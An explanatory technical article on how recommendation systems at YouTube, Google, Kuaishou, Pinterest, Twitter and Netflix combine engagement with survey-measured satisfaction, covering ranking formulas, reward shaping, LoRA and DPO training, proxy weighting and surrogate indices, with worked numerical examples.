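When a ranker adds predicted watch time and predicted satisfaction, enough engagement can make up for any amount of dissatisfaction. With a weight of 5, satisfaction adds at most five points, so a video predicted to be watched for over five minutes longer than another always ranks higher. YouTube's 2019 ranker worked roughly this way. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes its several competing objectives. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), these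 included measures of engagement and of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings, and engineers tuned the weights by hand.

If a viewer's chance of being satisfied doesn't depend on how long they watch, the product $E\hat p$ is the expected number of satisfying minutes. Raising $\hat p$ by 0.1 adds 1 point to the mystery's score but only 0.3 to the repair guide's, so satisfaction matters most for the videos people watch longest. If the satisfaction model overstates every probability by 10%, all the products rise by 10% and the order stays the same. In a sum, the same error has the effect of a 10% higher weight on satisfaction, which can change the order.

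Some platforms use a softer product. *Beyond Relevance* (2024), a paper on short-video search, gives the formula

$$\text{score}=\prod_{k}(1+p_k)^{\alpha_k}$$

where $p_k$ is a predicted behaviour and $\alpha_k$ controls its influence. Adding 1 prevents a prediction near zero from wiping out the whole score. If the platform in the example multiplied $E$ by $1+\hat p$, satisfaction could at most double a score, and the mystery would be back on top with 14 points, against 10.8 for travel. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum of $\log(1+p_k)$, so choosing a product doesn't free a platform from choosing weights.

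With a threshold, no amount of predicted watching can compensate for a low predicted answer, such as the mystery's. But small prediction errors can have large effects. If the prediction for the travel film fell from 0.80 to 0.74, its score under the threshold would fall from 6 to 0. Under multiplication, its score would fall only from 4.80 to 4.44, and it would still rank first. Meta's rule for the return question reduces this problem by demoting videos gradually.

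Engineers can change any of these formulas without retraining the ranker. The effect of survey answers used in training is harder to adjust, because it is spread through the ranker's parameters. But the platform computes a training signal after the person has watched, so the satisfaction model can use watch time, which is unknown at ranking time.

### Google's REINFORCE study

Christakopoulou and colleagues added predicted answers to the training of one of the several candidate generators that supply items to the ranker on a commercial Google platform. They presented the study at a workshop in 2021 and posted it online in 2022.

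That generator is a policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with parameters $\theta$, and it learns through REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. After a recommendation, REINFORCE raises the probability of the recommended item in proportion to the reward that followed:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_t\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\;R_t\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

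Here $R_t$ is the reward, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make item $a_t$ more likely. The fraction corrects for older policies having chosen the logged items, much as inverse propensity weighting corrects for who answers a survey. If the reward is watch time alone, ten minutes of watching raise an item's probability by the same amount whether the user was irritated or happy.

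The researchers therefore changed the reward to

$$R_t=R_t^{\text{engagement}}\times g(\hat p_t)$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the imputed probability that the user was satisfied with the item, and $g$ is a function that they varied. The engagement comes from the log, but the satisfaction is nearly always a prediction.

#### The shared network

One network produces both the policy and the satisfaction predictions. A recurrent neural network, which processes a user's history one item at a time, turns that history into a list of numbers. The model combines these with context, such as the time of day and the device, to form the user's state. Each item also has a list of numbers, called its embedding. The policy head, one of two output branches, uses the state and the embeddings to choose items. The other, the imputation head, passes the same numbers through a few layers of its own to predict whether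 the user would give an item four or five stars.

Sharing a representation with the policy lets the imputation head use what the network has learned about users and items from behaviour data, which is far more plentiful than survey answers. But in ordinary training, an error changes every parameter that contributed to it, so a few noisy survey answers could distort the representation the policy depends on. The researchers prevent this with a stopped gradient, which lets the imputation head use the shared representation as input while its errors change only its own layers. They also train the policy on engagement alone at first and add the imputed satisfaction once the imputation head is good enough.

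In tests on held-out answers, time spent on an item predicted the rating less well than the item's identity did, but adding time spent to the other item features improved the predictions considerably. The user's state alone predicted ratings as well as all the item features together, and using both gave the best predictions.

The result for the user's state suggests that much of the model's accuracy may come from predicting which users tend to give high ratings. That doesn't help to choose between items for the same user.

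#### Why the hinge did better than plain multiplication

The simplest choice is $g(\hat p)=\hat p$, which gives plain multiplication. In live tests, this reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement. The researchers got better results from a hinge:

$$g(\hat p)=\begin{cases}\hat p & \text{if }\hat p>0.75\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They explain that the reward has to clearly separate highly satisfying items from less satisfying ones. Multiplying engagement by the predicted answer often doesn't do this, because most predictions are fairly high and close together, while engagement varies widely. Suppose one item gets 10 minutes of viewing with $\hat p=0.70$ and another gets 7 minutes with $\hat p=0.90$. Multiplication gives rewards of 7.0 and 6.3, so the less satisfying item earns more. The hinge gives rewards of 0 and 6.3.

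Squaring the probabilities would also reverse the order, giving rewards of 4.9 and 5.67. This fits the study's finding that an exponent above 1 slightly improved plain multiplication but made no significant difference to the hinge.

A reward of zero makes the update for that recommendation zero, so it doesn't directly lower the item's probability. But the policy's probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the probabilities of satisfying items lowers those of others. If the model predicted less than 0.75 for everything that a hard-to-please user watched, the hinge would also prevent the policy from learning anything from that user's views. Christakopoulou and colleagues chose the threshold based on the distributions of actual answers and predictions, and they don't report results by type of user.

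#### Actual answers and predicted ones

The A/B test ran for more than a month on a fixed set of randomly assigned traffic. The control group had the same kind of generator with engagement as its only reward. The results fall into three kinds:

| Kind of evidence | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Actual survey answers | Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| | One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Engagement combined with predicted answers | Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
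| | Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Other behaviour | Likes | +0.53% |
| | Dislikes | −1.11% |
| | Dismissals | −3.03% |

The study's main measures are satisfied and unsatisfying engagement, which combine behaviour with predictions from another satisfaction model. The paper confusingly calls that model's scores "ground truth", though they are also predictions. Actual survey answers appear only in the first two rows.

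The researchers used predictions because actual answers are too rare to detect small effects. If half of all answers are five stars, for example, a relative increase of 0.48% raises the share from 50% to 50.24%. Reliably detecting this increase would take roughly 700,000 answers per group, or 35 million surveys at a response rate of 2%. The paper describes the changes in satisfied and unsatisfying engagement as statistically significant but gives no significance test for the changes in survey answers.

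The model behind the measure has a different design and different inputs from the imputation head, so the generator couldn't improve its results just by exploiting the imputation head's errors. But both models predict survey answers, and if irritated people tend not to answer, both could overrate the same items. The researchers found that predicting a probability of satisfaction worked better than predicting the number of stars, and suggest this may be because the measure's model was trained in a similar way. A design can therefore score well partly because it resembles the measuring model.

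The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are useful evidence because the imputation head used none of them as inputs or labels. Together with the actual survey answers, they make it likely that the new reward improved what people saw. The effects are small, but the test changed only one of several candidate generators.

YouTube later trained its ranker, the Learned Ranking Function, with users' satisfaction with what they watch as the main reward. Wu and colleagues measure this satisfaction much as in the REINFORCE study. The first version to launch raised long-term satisfaction on this measure by 0.21% (confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%).

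### Kuaishou's separate path for survey answers

In January 2026, Li and colleagues published Kuaishou's system EASQ (End-to-End Alignment of user Satisfaction via Questionnaire), which trains the ranker on real answers instead of imputed ones.

The questionnaire is a small bar at the bottom of the video player with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without interrupting the video. The bar appears after seven seconds or half of the video, so users can answer while still watching, closer to the moment of experience than in most surveys.

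Li and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour. People engaged less than usual with videos they called dissatisfying and more than usual with videos they called satisfying, so they weren't answering at random. But this agreement doesn't show how much the answers add to behavioural data, because the questionnaire would be unnecessary if the two always agreed.

EASQ extends EMER, a ranker that He, Xu and colleagues built to replace Kuaishou's hand-designed formula (*An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, 2025). EMER takes all the candidates for a request, along with their predicted behaviours, and compares them using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learns from pairs of videos to rank, for example, one that someone liked and shared above one that they only liked. It is also trained to agree with the order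 that each predicted behaviour implies. EMER has no explicit sum to which a satisfaction term could be added, so training is the natural place to use the answers.

#### How low-rank parameters protect sparse labels

EASQ keeps the behavioural data from overwhelming the few survey answers by training separate parameters on the answers. It does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique for adjusting large networks with little computation.

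Suppose a layer of the ranker multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA adds a second matrix that is the product of two thin ones:

$$h=W_0x,\qquad h_{\text{LoRA}}=BAx$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. If $d$ and $k$ are both 1,000, $W_0$ has a million parameters. With $r=8$, $A$ and $B$ together have only 16,000, which is a more reasonable number to learn from sparse answers.

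The network then splits into two paths, one for ranking and one for predicting satisfaction. With $\text{sg}$ for a stopped gradient, their inputs are

$$h_{\text{main}}=h+\text{sg}(h_{\text{LoRA}}),\qquad h_{\text{satis}}=\text{sg}(h)+h_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The two inputs contain the same numbers and differ only in which parameters each path can change. Errors in predicting behaviour can change $W_0$ but not $A$ or $B$, and the reverse holds for errors in predicting satisfaction. The large volume of behavioural data therefore can't overwrite what the model learned from the answers, and a few noisy answers can't destabilise the main ranker.

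Google's design stops gradients in only one direction and has no survey-specific parameters in the lower part of the network. If behaviour-based training discards a video feature because it doesn't predict clicks, Google's imputation head can't recover that feature from the shared representation. EASQ's matrices $A$ and $B$ work directly on the input, so they can extract information that the input contains but $W_0$ ignores.

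Above this split, each path has several small "expert" networks and a gate that sets how much each one contributes for a given input and can turn off any number of them. The satisfaction path worked best with fewer experts than the main path, presumably because there are too few survey answers to train many.

#### Direct preference optimisation

When the system serves videos, it ranks them using only the main path's score, $\hat y$, not the satisfaction path's output. The answers influence that score through $h_{\text{LoRA}}$ and an additional loss, which Li and colleagues adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

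Ordinary DPO starts from the goal of earning a high reward $r$ without moving too far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for differing. The best policy under this goal is

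$$\pi(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$. DPO then assumes that people prefer output $x^+$ to output $x^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big)$, the pairwise formula that satisfaction models also use. The $Z$ terms cancel, which leaves the loss

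$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

This lets developers train the model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. To see what the reference does, let $\Delta=\log\pi(x^+)-\log\pi(x^-)$ be the gap between the two outputs under the model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same gap under the reference. If a share $q$ of people prefer $x^+$, the average loss is smallest when

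$$\Delta=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When people are evenly split, the last term is zero, so the model keeps its previous gap. The frozen reference therefore limits change wherever people have no clear preference.

EASQ uses the same formula but puts the main path's score $\hat y$ in place of $\pi$ and the satisfaction path's score $\hat s$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A stopped gradient prevents this loss from changing the satisfaction path. Li and colleagues keep training that path on new answers because interests on a video platform change constantly and a frozen reference would soon go out of date.

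When users are evenly split between two videos, ordinary DPO preserves the earlier model's gap between them. With the swap, EASQ's loss instead pulls the ranker towards the satisfaction path's gap, which changes during training. The reference therefore no longer restrains the ranker. The ordinary behavioural loss does, along with the low weight that developers can give to the preference loss. DPO's derivation also doesn't fully apply to EASQ, because it assumes probabilities that add up to one, and EASQ uses ranking scores.

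The choice of reference may have only a modest effect in practice. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose a user preferred video $x^+$, and the ranker already scores it twice as high as $x^-$. If the satisfaction path scores $x^+$ eight times as high as $x^-$, the loss widens the ranker's gap at 53% of the maximum strength. If the satisfaction path instead scores $x^-$ eight times as high as $x^+$, the strength is still 43%. In both cases, the loss pushes the ranker towards the video the user preferred, so most of the information comes from the users' answers.

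The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{main}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{satis}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{DPO}}$$

and its three parts change different parameters:

| Loss | Learns from | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{main}}$ | Behaviour | $W_0$ and the main experts |
| $L_{\text{satis}}$ | Answers | $A$, $B$ and the satisfaction experts |
| $L_{\text{DPO}}$ | Answers, with the satisfaction path as reference | $W_0$ and the main experts |

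The separation is therefore incomplete by design. Survey answers do change the main ranker, but only through a loss whose strength the developers control.

#### Results against other methods

Li and colleagues compared EASQ with three alternatives that also use questionnaire answers, rebuilding each on EMER. The first adds the answers to EMER's ordinary training, the second adds an imputation head like Google's, and the third is SAQRec, Kuaishou's earlier system with imputed answers. The table shows how often a satisfying video ranked first or in the top ten in two settings on the platform.

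| Method | First, setting 1 | Top ten, setting 1 | First, setting 2 | Top ten, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMER with answers | 43.8% | 90.6% | 47.0% | 93.8% |
| Imputation head | 44.6% | 90.8% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| SAQRec | 46.9% | 90.6% | 48.1% | 94.3% |
| EASQ | 47.7% | 90.8% | 51.1% | 95.0% |

EASQ has the best results on every measure except the top-ten measure in setting 1, where the imputation head leads by 0.01 percentage points. Averaged across six ranking measures, EASQ beats the strongest alternative by about 2.9% in setting 1 and 3.4% in setting 2. Google's study used imputed satisfaction to shape the reward of a candidate generator, so this comparison doesn't show how well that approach works.

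The researchers also removed parts of EASQ to see what each contributes. Performance dropped most without the low-rank matrices, which supports the idea that sparse answers need their own parameters. It also dropped when they replaced the experts with a single network or left out the preference loss. Without that loss, the answers could affect the final ranking only through $h_{\text{LoRA}}$, which was evidently not enough.

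#### The seven-day A/B tests

The live tests covered both settings and compared EASQ with the existing production ranker on 5.1% of Kuaishou's main traffic.

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Video views | +0.634% | +0.840% |
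| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These results include actual answers, which the live test of SAQRec didn't report. Both kinds of answer moved in the right direction in both settings. Li and colleagues say the gains on the main measures are statistically significant but give no confidence intervals.

The results have two weaknesses. First, video views rose by more than watch time, so the average view became slightly shorter. If some of the extra views were videos that people abandoned within seconds, the trigger rule would have excluded them from the questionnaire. Li and colleagues also don't describe any correction for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Second, EASQ added new expert networks to the main ranker as well as survey answers, so some of the increase in watch time may come from a better network. Testing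 the same network without the answers would have separated the two effects.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later Kuaishou paper, measures how well each ranker's order agrees with the order implied by each of eight predicted behaviours. EASQ agreed less than EMER on seven of them. For predicted watch time, the score fell from 0.667 to 0.598, where 0.5 means no agreement. Yet actual watch time rose in EASQ's live tests. A ranker can evidently follow the watch-time predictions less closely and still increase watching, perhaps because satisfied people go on to watch more videos.

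Shao and colleagues then improved EASQ without collecting more answers. Their method gives more weight in training to pairs of videos whose behavioural predictions conflict, such as when one has the higher predicted watch time and the other the higher predicted chance of a like. On three million samples, the model's uncertainty, which reflects such conflicts, had a correlation of 0.65 with the mismatch between the behavioural and questionnaire orders. The share of cases in which a satisfying video came first rose from 48.5% to 53.1%. In a seven-day live test, watch time was 0.221% higher than with EASQ, but the reported results contain no survey answers.

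### Choosing the weight on satisfaction

In the sum $E+w\hat p$, the weight $w$ is an exchange rate between minutes and satisfaction. At $w=5$, one more predicted minute is worth as much as 20 percentage points more chance of satisfaction. At $w=20$, it is worth only 5 points. The order of the three videos in the first example depends on it:

| Weight | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | Mystery, travel, repair |
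| 10 to 12.7 | Travel, mystery, repair |
| 12.7 to 20 | Travel, repair, mystery |
| Above 20 | Repair, travel, mystery |

Choosing a row means deciding how many minutes of watch time to give up for a more satisfied user. The platform would still have to decide this even if it knew exactly how long each person would watch and what they would answer, so more data wouldn't show which row is correct.

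In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest describe how platforms usually set ranking weights. Engineers analyse logs and run repeated live experiments with different weights, and decision makers then weigh the trade-offs in the results. The process often takes weeks to months. They write that the weights have no "ground-truth" correct setting.

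Experiments can still eliminate bad choices. Suppose tests of three weights gave these invented results:

| Weight | Watch time | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1% | +0.5% |
| 10 | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| 15 | −0.6% | +0.7% |

A weight of 15 is worse than 10 on both measures, so the company can reject it however it values the two. The other weights, 5 and 10, form a Pareto frontier, meaning that neither measure can be improved by switching between them without a loss on the other. Moving from 5 to 10 lowers watch time by 0.3 points and raises satisfied answers by 0.3 points. The choice depends on how much the company values each measure.

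Pinterest's system draws such a frontier from logged experiments. For each request, it chooses one of 49 combinations of two weights, and decision makers control the overall trade-off with a single setting. In a live test, it raised successful sessions, a core engagement measure, by 0.13%. The system balances two behaviours, saving a pin and viewing related pins, so its personal weights reflect what each user is likely to do rather than which trade-off the user would choose. The same method could include predicted survey answers.

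The judgement can also be expressed as constraints, though someone still has to decide which goal to maximise and how far the others may fall. YouTube's Learned Ranking Function maximises its satisfaction reward while keeping secondary goals above set levels. The system adjusts the weights automatically to meet these constraints, which engineers tune in live experiments. This is more stable than using fixed weights, whose effects can shift whenever the underlying model changes. Wu and colleagues report that the same change to the model's design changed performance on a secondary goal by 13.15% under fixed weights and by 1.46% with the constraints.

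The judgement is harder to notice in formulas that have no obvious weight. Multiplying minutes by $\hat p$ treats an unsatisfying minute as worth nothing, while a sum still gives it full credit as engagement. A platform could instead treat unsatisfying minutes as a loss and rank by

$$E\big[\hat p-c\,(1-\hat p)\big]$$

where $c$ is the harm of an unsatisfying minute relative to the benefit of a satisfying one. With $c=1$, the mystery scores −2, travel 3.6 and repair 2.7. The plain product is simply the case $c=0$, which is a debatable assumption for someone who is losing sleep. Google's threshold of 0.75 also embodies a judgement, since it gives no credit for time on an item that the model thinks has a 70% chance of satisfying the user.

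In EASQ, the corresponding choice is $\lambda_2$, the weight on the preference loss. Li and colleagues tried several values and measured how well the resulting rankings matched questionnaire answers. The match improved as $\lambda_2$ rose, then worsened as it rose further, which they attribute to weaker learning from behaviour. The best $\lambda_1$ differed between the two settings. Once a platform has accepted survey answers as its standard, this procedure finds the weights that best reproduce them, but it doesn't determine how much watch time the platform should give up for them. Kuaishou didn't have to make that trade-off in these tests because watch time and satisfaction rose together.

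A platform can also estimate weights from its past experiments, but someone first has to choose the outcome that the weights should improve.

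## Choosing and weighting proxies with surveys and past experiments

A platform that uses survey answers as its outcome can also use them to decide which behaviours to trust as proxies. If people who finish a video usually call it worth their time, and people who comment on one often don't, finishing should count for more than commenting in the ranking score. However, a behaviour that correlates with satisfaction in the logs can still be a bad one to increase.

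### Regressing answers on behaviour

The obvious method is a regression. For every view with an answer $y$, the platform takes the behaviours $x_1,\dots,x_K$, such as minutes watched and whether the user liked the video, and fits

$$y=b_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_kx_k+e$$

choosing the coefficients $b_k$ that make the errors $e$ as small as possible. The coefficients could then serve as ranking weights.

But they describe differences between logged views, and a new weight changes which views happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform has equal numbers of light and heavy users and turns on autoplay, which starts another video whenever one ends.

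| Users | Minutes a day | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Light, before autoplay | 20 | 50% |
| Heavy, before autoplay | 60 | 80% |
| Light, with autoplay | 30 | 47% |
| Heavy, with autoplay | 70 | 77% |

Before the change, an increase of 40 minutes corresponds to an increase of 30 percentage points in satisfaction, or 0.75 points per minute. The regression therefore predicts that ten extra minutes will raise satisfaction by 7.5 points, but satisfaction falls by 3 points. If the platform repeats the regression with autoplay on, it gets 0.75 points per minute again, so it can detect the mistake only by comparing users with and without autoplay.

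Heavy users in this example are happier for reasons that also make them watch more, such as liking the kind of video the platform offers. Comparing the same person across days removes these lasting differences between people, but someone with a free evening may both watch more and enjoy it more. The ten minutes that autoplay adds also differ from other viewing because users didn't choose them.

Better statistics may not solve this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied how many advertisements people heard. Researchers compared the experiment's results with estimates made from ordinary logs using detailed controls and several methods designed to remove confounding. The estimates were often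 biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The regression is still useful for predicting answers as long as new views resemble the old ones, and a satisfaction model only has to predict answers. Even then, its predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation.

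### One trusted signal

A platform with no survey answers can't run this regression. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, replace the answers with one behaviour whose meaning is fairly clear, which they call an anchor. They tried this on Twitter's notifications about tweets, using three days of data from millions of users. The anchor $A$ was pressing the "See less often" button. They assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

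Let $V$ be 1 if the user values a notification and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes $V$, but if only unvalued notifications get the button press, then for any combination of other behaviours $b$,

$$P(A=1\mid b)=P(V=0\mid b)\;P(A=1\mid V=0,b)$$

and so

$$P(V=1\mid b)=1-\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{P(A=1\mid V=0,b)}$$

In words, the method counts the complaints and scales them up to allow for people who dislike a notification without complaining.

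In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 notifications, users value half. They click on 1,500 and press "See less often" on 20 of those. If users press that button on 4% of the unvalued notifications they click, 20 presses imply 500 unvalued notifications, so users value the other 1,000, or 67% of those they clicked. Users also reply to 600 of the clicked notifications and press the button on two of these. At the same 4% rate, two presses imply 50 unvalued notifications, so users value 92% of those they replied to. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click, and the platform has learned this without choosing a weight for either.

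The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- It must carry information about value whatever else the user does. If people pressed the button equally often on valued and unvalued notifications, the presses would reveal nothing.
- It must not influence the other behaviours in the model. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
- Once someone presses it, the press must be equally strong evidence whether or not they clicked first.

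The 4% also has to be estimated. Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random to estimate how people behave towards notifications they don't value, assuming that users valued none of the random ones. They also assumed that users valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm had chosen. Both assumptions are rough guesses, and Milli and colleagues call the procedure heuristic.

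The model also has to describe how behaviours depend on one another. In the example, if users press the button on 2% of all unvalued notifications, a model that ignores the effect of clicking would use 2% instead of 4% for the clicked ones. It would then estimate that 1,000 of the 1,500 clicked notifications were unvalued, making a click evidence that a notification was not valued. Something very similar happened with the real data, where people were more likely to press "See less often" after opening or clicking on a notification, presumably because they then knew what it contained. The table gives the estimated probability of value for each behaviour, with and without this dependence in the model.

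| Behaviour | Link left out | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

A third model, which treated all behaviours as independent once value is known, produced mostly negative probabilities.

The full model also captures combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.91), but much weaker evidence if the user was already in the app and clicked the notification in the notifications tab (0.64).

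The order of the behaviours is more believable than the probabilities. If users in the invented example valued 80% of all notifications instead of half, the same data would imply that they valued 87% of those they clicked and 97% of those they replied to. The order would stay the same, but the 0.65 can't be read as a calibrated probability because it depends on the platform's assumption about how many notifications users value overall.

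A more serious problem is that users don't always report regret. Priya often wishes she hadn't watched celebrity gossip, but she never presses "See less often" on it, so the model would count it as valuable to her. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether their measure predicts what users say in surveys, but they didn't do this and instead judged the model by whether its ordering looked reasonable.

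Some evidence from Facebook supports trusting negative feedback in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2022 analysis there found that ranking with a model of dislikes, trained partly on people closing posts with the X in the corner, raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%. Because this was an experiment with a survey outcome, it directly supports using negative feedback, though not the rest of the anchor method.

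### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, presents an algorithm that tries to infer user satisfaction with even less supervision. The algorithm takes the user, the item and the user's feedback as input, but no one defines what a click or a skip means.

The method assumes that a given user reacts in the same way to all items that satisfy them, and likewise for items that disappoint them or leave them indifferent. The item therefore affects their feedback only through how they feel about it. If the feedback makes it much easier to guess which item the user was shown, the user must have been satisfied or disappointed.

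"Much easier" has an exact meaning here. Let $r$ be 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. If people are indifferent more than half of the time, and feedback $y$ reveals the user's state perfectly, then feedback that signals indifference must satisfy

$$P(a\mid y,s)=\frac{P(r=0\mid a,s)\,P(a\mid s)}{P(r=0\mid s)}\le 2\,P(a\mid s)$$

because the first factor in the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is more than one half. Suppose the system shows ten videos equally often. Before any feedback, each has a 10% chance of being the one on screen. If a certain reaction raises the chance for one video to 35%, which is above the limit of 20%, the algorithm concludes that the user wasn't indifferent.

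The algorithm still can't distinguish strong positive reactions from strong negative ones. An early version with only two states sometimes learned to maximise clearly negative feedback. The researchers therefore built in one rule, that a dislike never indicates satisfaction. Like the anchor method, this method depends on a trusted negative signal.

They tested it on logs from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, against a reward that engineers had designed by hand. With three states, clicks were 6.7% higher (95% interval −0.1% to +15.2%), likes 2.9% higher (−1.5% to +5.4%) and dislikes 7.2% higher (−24.9% to +27.4%), but all three intervals include zero. With two states, dislikes rose by 33.7%, and the interval excluded zero. So the third state evidently matters, but the results don't show that the method beats the engineers' reward, and they include no survey answers.

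The assumptions fail for Priya's two videos. She watched each for six minutes, but in opposite states, so we can't tell from the feedback which state she was in.

### Surrogates and Prentice's criterion

An A/B test separates the effects of a change from differences between users, but a short test can't measure long-term retention and often collects too few survey answers. Platforms therefore estimate the effect on these outcomes from a surrogate, an outcome they can measure sooner or more easily.

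The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may use white-blood-cell counts to judge an AIDS drug instead of waiting to see how many patients die. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for when this is legitimate. As *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) puts it, the long-term outcome has to be independent of the treatment once the short-term outcomes are known:

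$$Y\perp T\mid S$$

Here $T$ is 1 for people who get the change and 0 for the rest, $S$ is the set of short-term measures, and $Y$ is the outcome of interest. Suppose two people watch the same amount, return equally often and skip the same number of videos, but only one has autoplay. Under Prentice's criterion, knowing which one has autoplay shouldn't help predict who is more satisfied. If autoplay irritates people in a way that none of these measures captures, the criterion fails.

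One measure rarely carries the whole effect of a change, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many into a surrogate index. The platform first uses historical data to learn the expected outcome for each combination of short-term measures and user characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(S,X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]$$

It then calculates this prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compares the averages of the two groups, which have $n_1$ and $n_0$ members:

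$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\mu(S_i,X_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0}\mu(S_i,X_i)$$

For this to equal the true effect on average, users must get the change at random, and all of its effect on $Y$ must come through the short-term measures. The historical relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be causal and must still hold in the new experiment. In the autoplay example, the relationship was not causal, because heavy users were happier for other reasons. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where many participants found these assumptions dubious for their own platforms. Those from media companies doubted that anyone could ever fully remove the confounding between short-term and long-term engagement.

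The index can also look more certain than it is. If it accounts for 4% of the variation in answers, as the predictions with a correlation of 0.2 do, its standard error is only a fifth of what the actual answers from the same people would give. The interval is narrow because the predictions vary little, and it doesn't account for the chance that the index is wrong.

### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, even though the two normally rise together. This can happen even if watching more is good for every user and the change affects satisfaction only through watch time.

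Suppose half of the users come to look something up and the other half come to browse. These numbers are again invented:

| | Value of one more minute | Change in minutes | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | +3 points | −1 | −3 points |
| Browsing | +0.5 points | +4 | +2 points |
| Average | +1.75 points | +1.5 | −0.5 points |

Average watch time rises by 1.5 minutes, and an average minute is worth 1.75 points, so a surrogate that does not distinguish between the two groups predicts a gain of about 2.6 points. But satisfaction falls by half a point, because the change reduces watch time among the people who value each minute most. An index that includes the reason for the visit in $X$ would predict this fall correctly, but the platform has to know that the reason matters and be able to infer it.

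Researchers deliberately worsened the results of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. People at first put more effort into refining their queries, which looks like engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Most of the experts who met with Sigerson and colleagues didn't think such reversals were common. Microsoft once reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction had later become significant in the other. But there is little systematic public evidence, and the experts said one of the main exceptions was changes to content quality or relevance signals, which are the kind of change that surveys are supposed to guide.

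### Netflix's test on 200 experiments

Netflix ran the largest published check of a surrogate index on a recommender. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 past A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups, to compare decisions based on two weeks of data with decisions based on 63 days.

Their index is simple. It predicts a user's daily average over 63 days from the same measure on each of the first 14 days:

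$$\mu_i=\beta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{14}\beta_tY_{it}$$

Because it predicts an outcome from early values of that outcome, they call it an auto-surrogate.

The index and the full 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. A rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect after 63 days. Those launches would have included 65% of all the changes with such an effect, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

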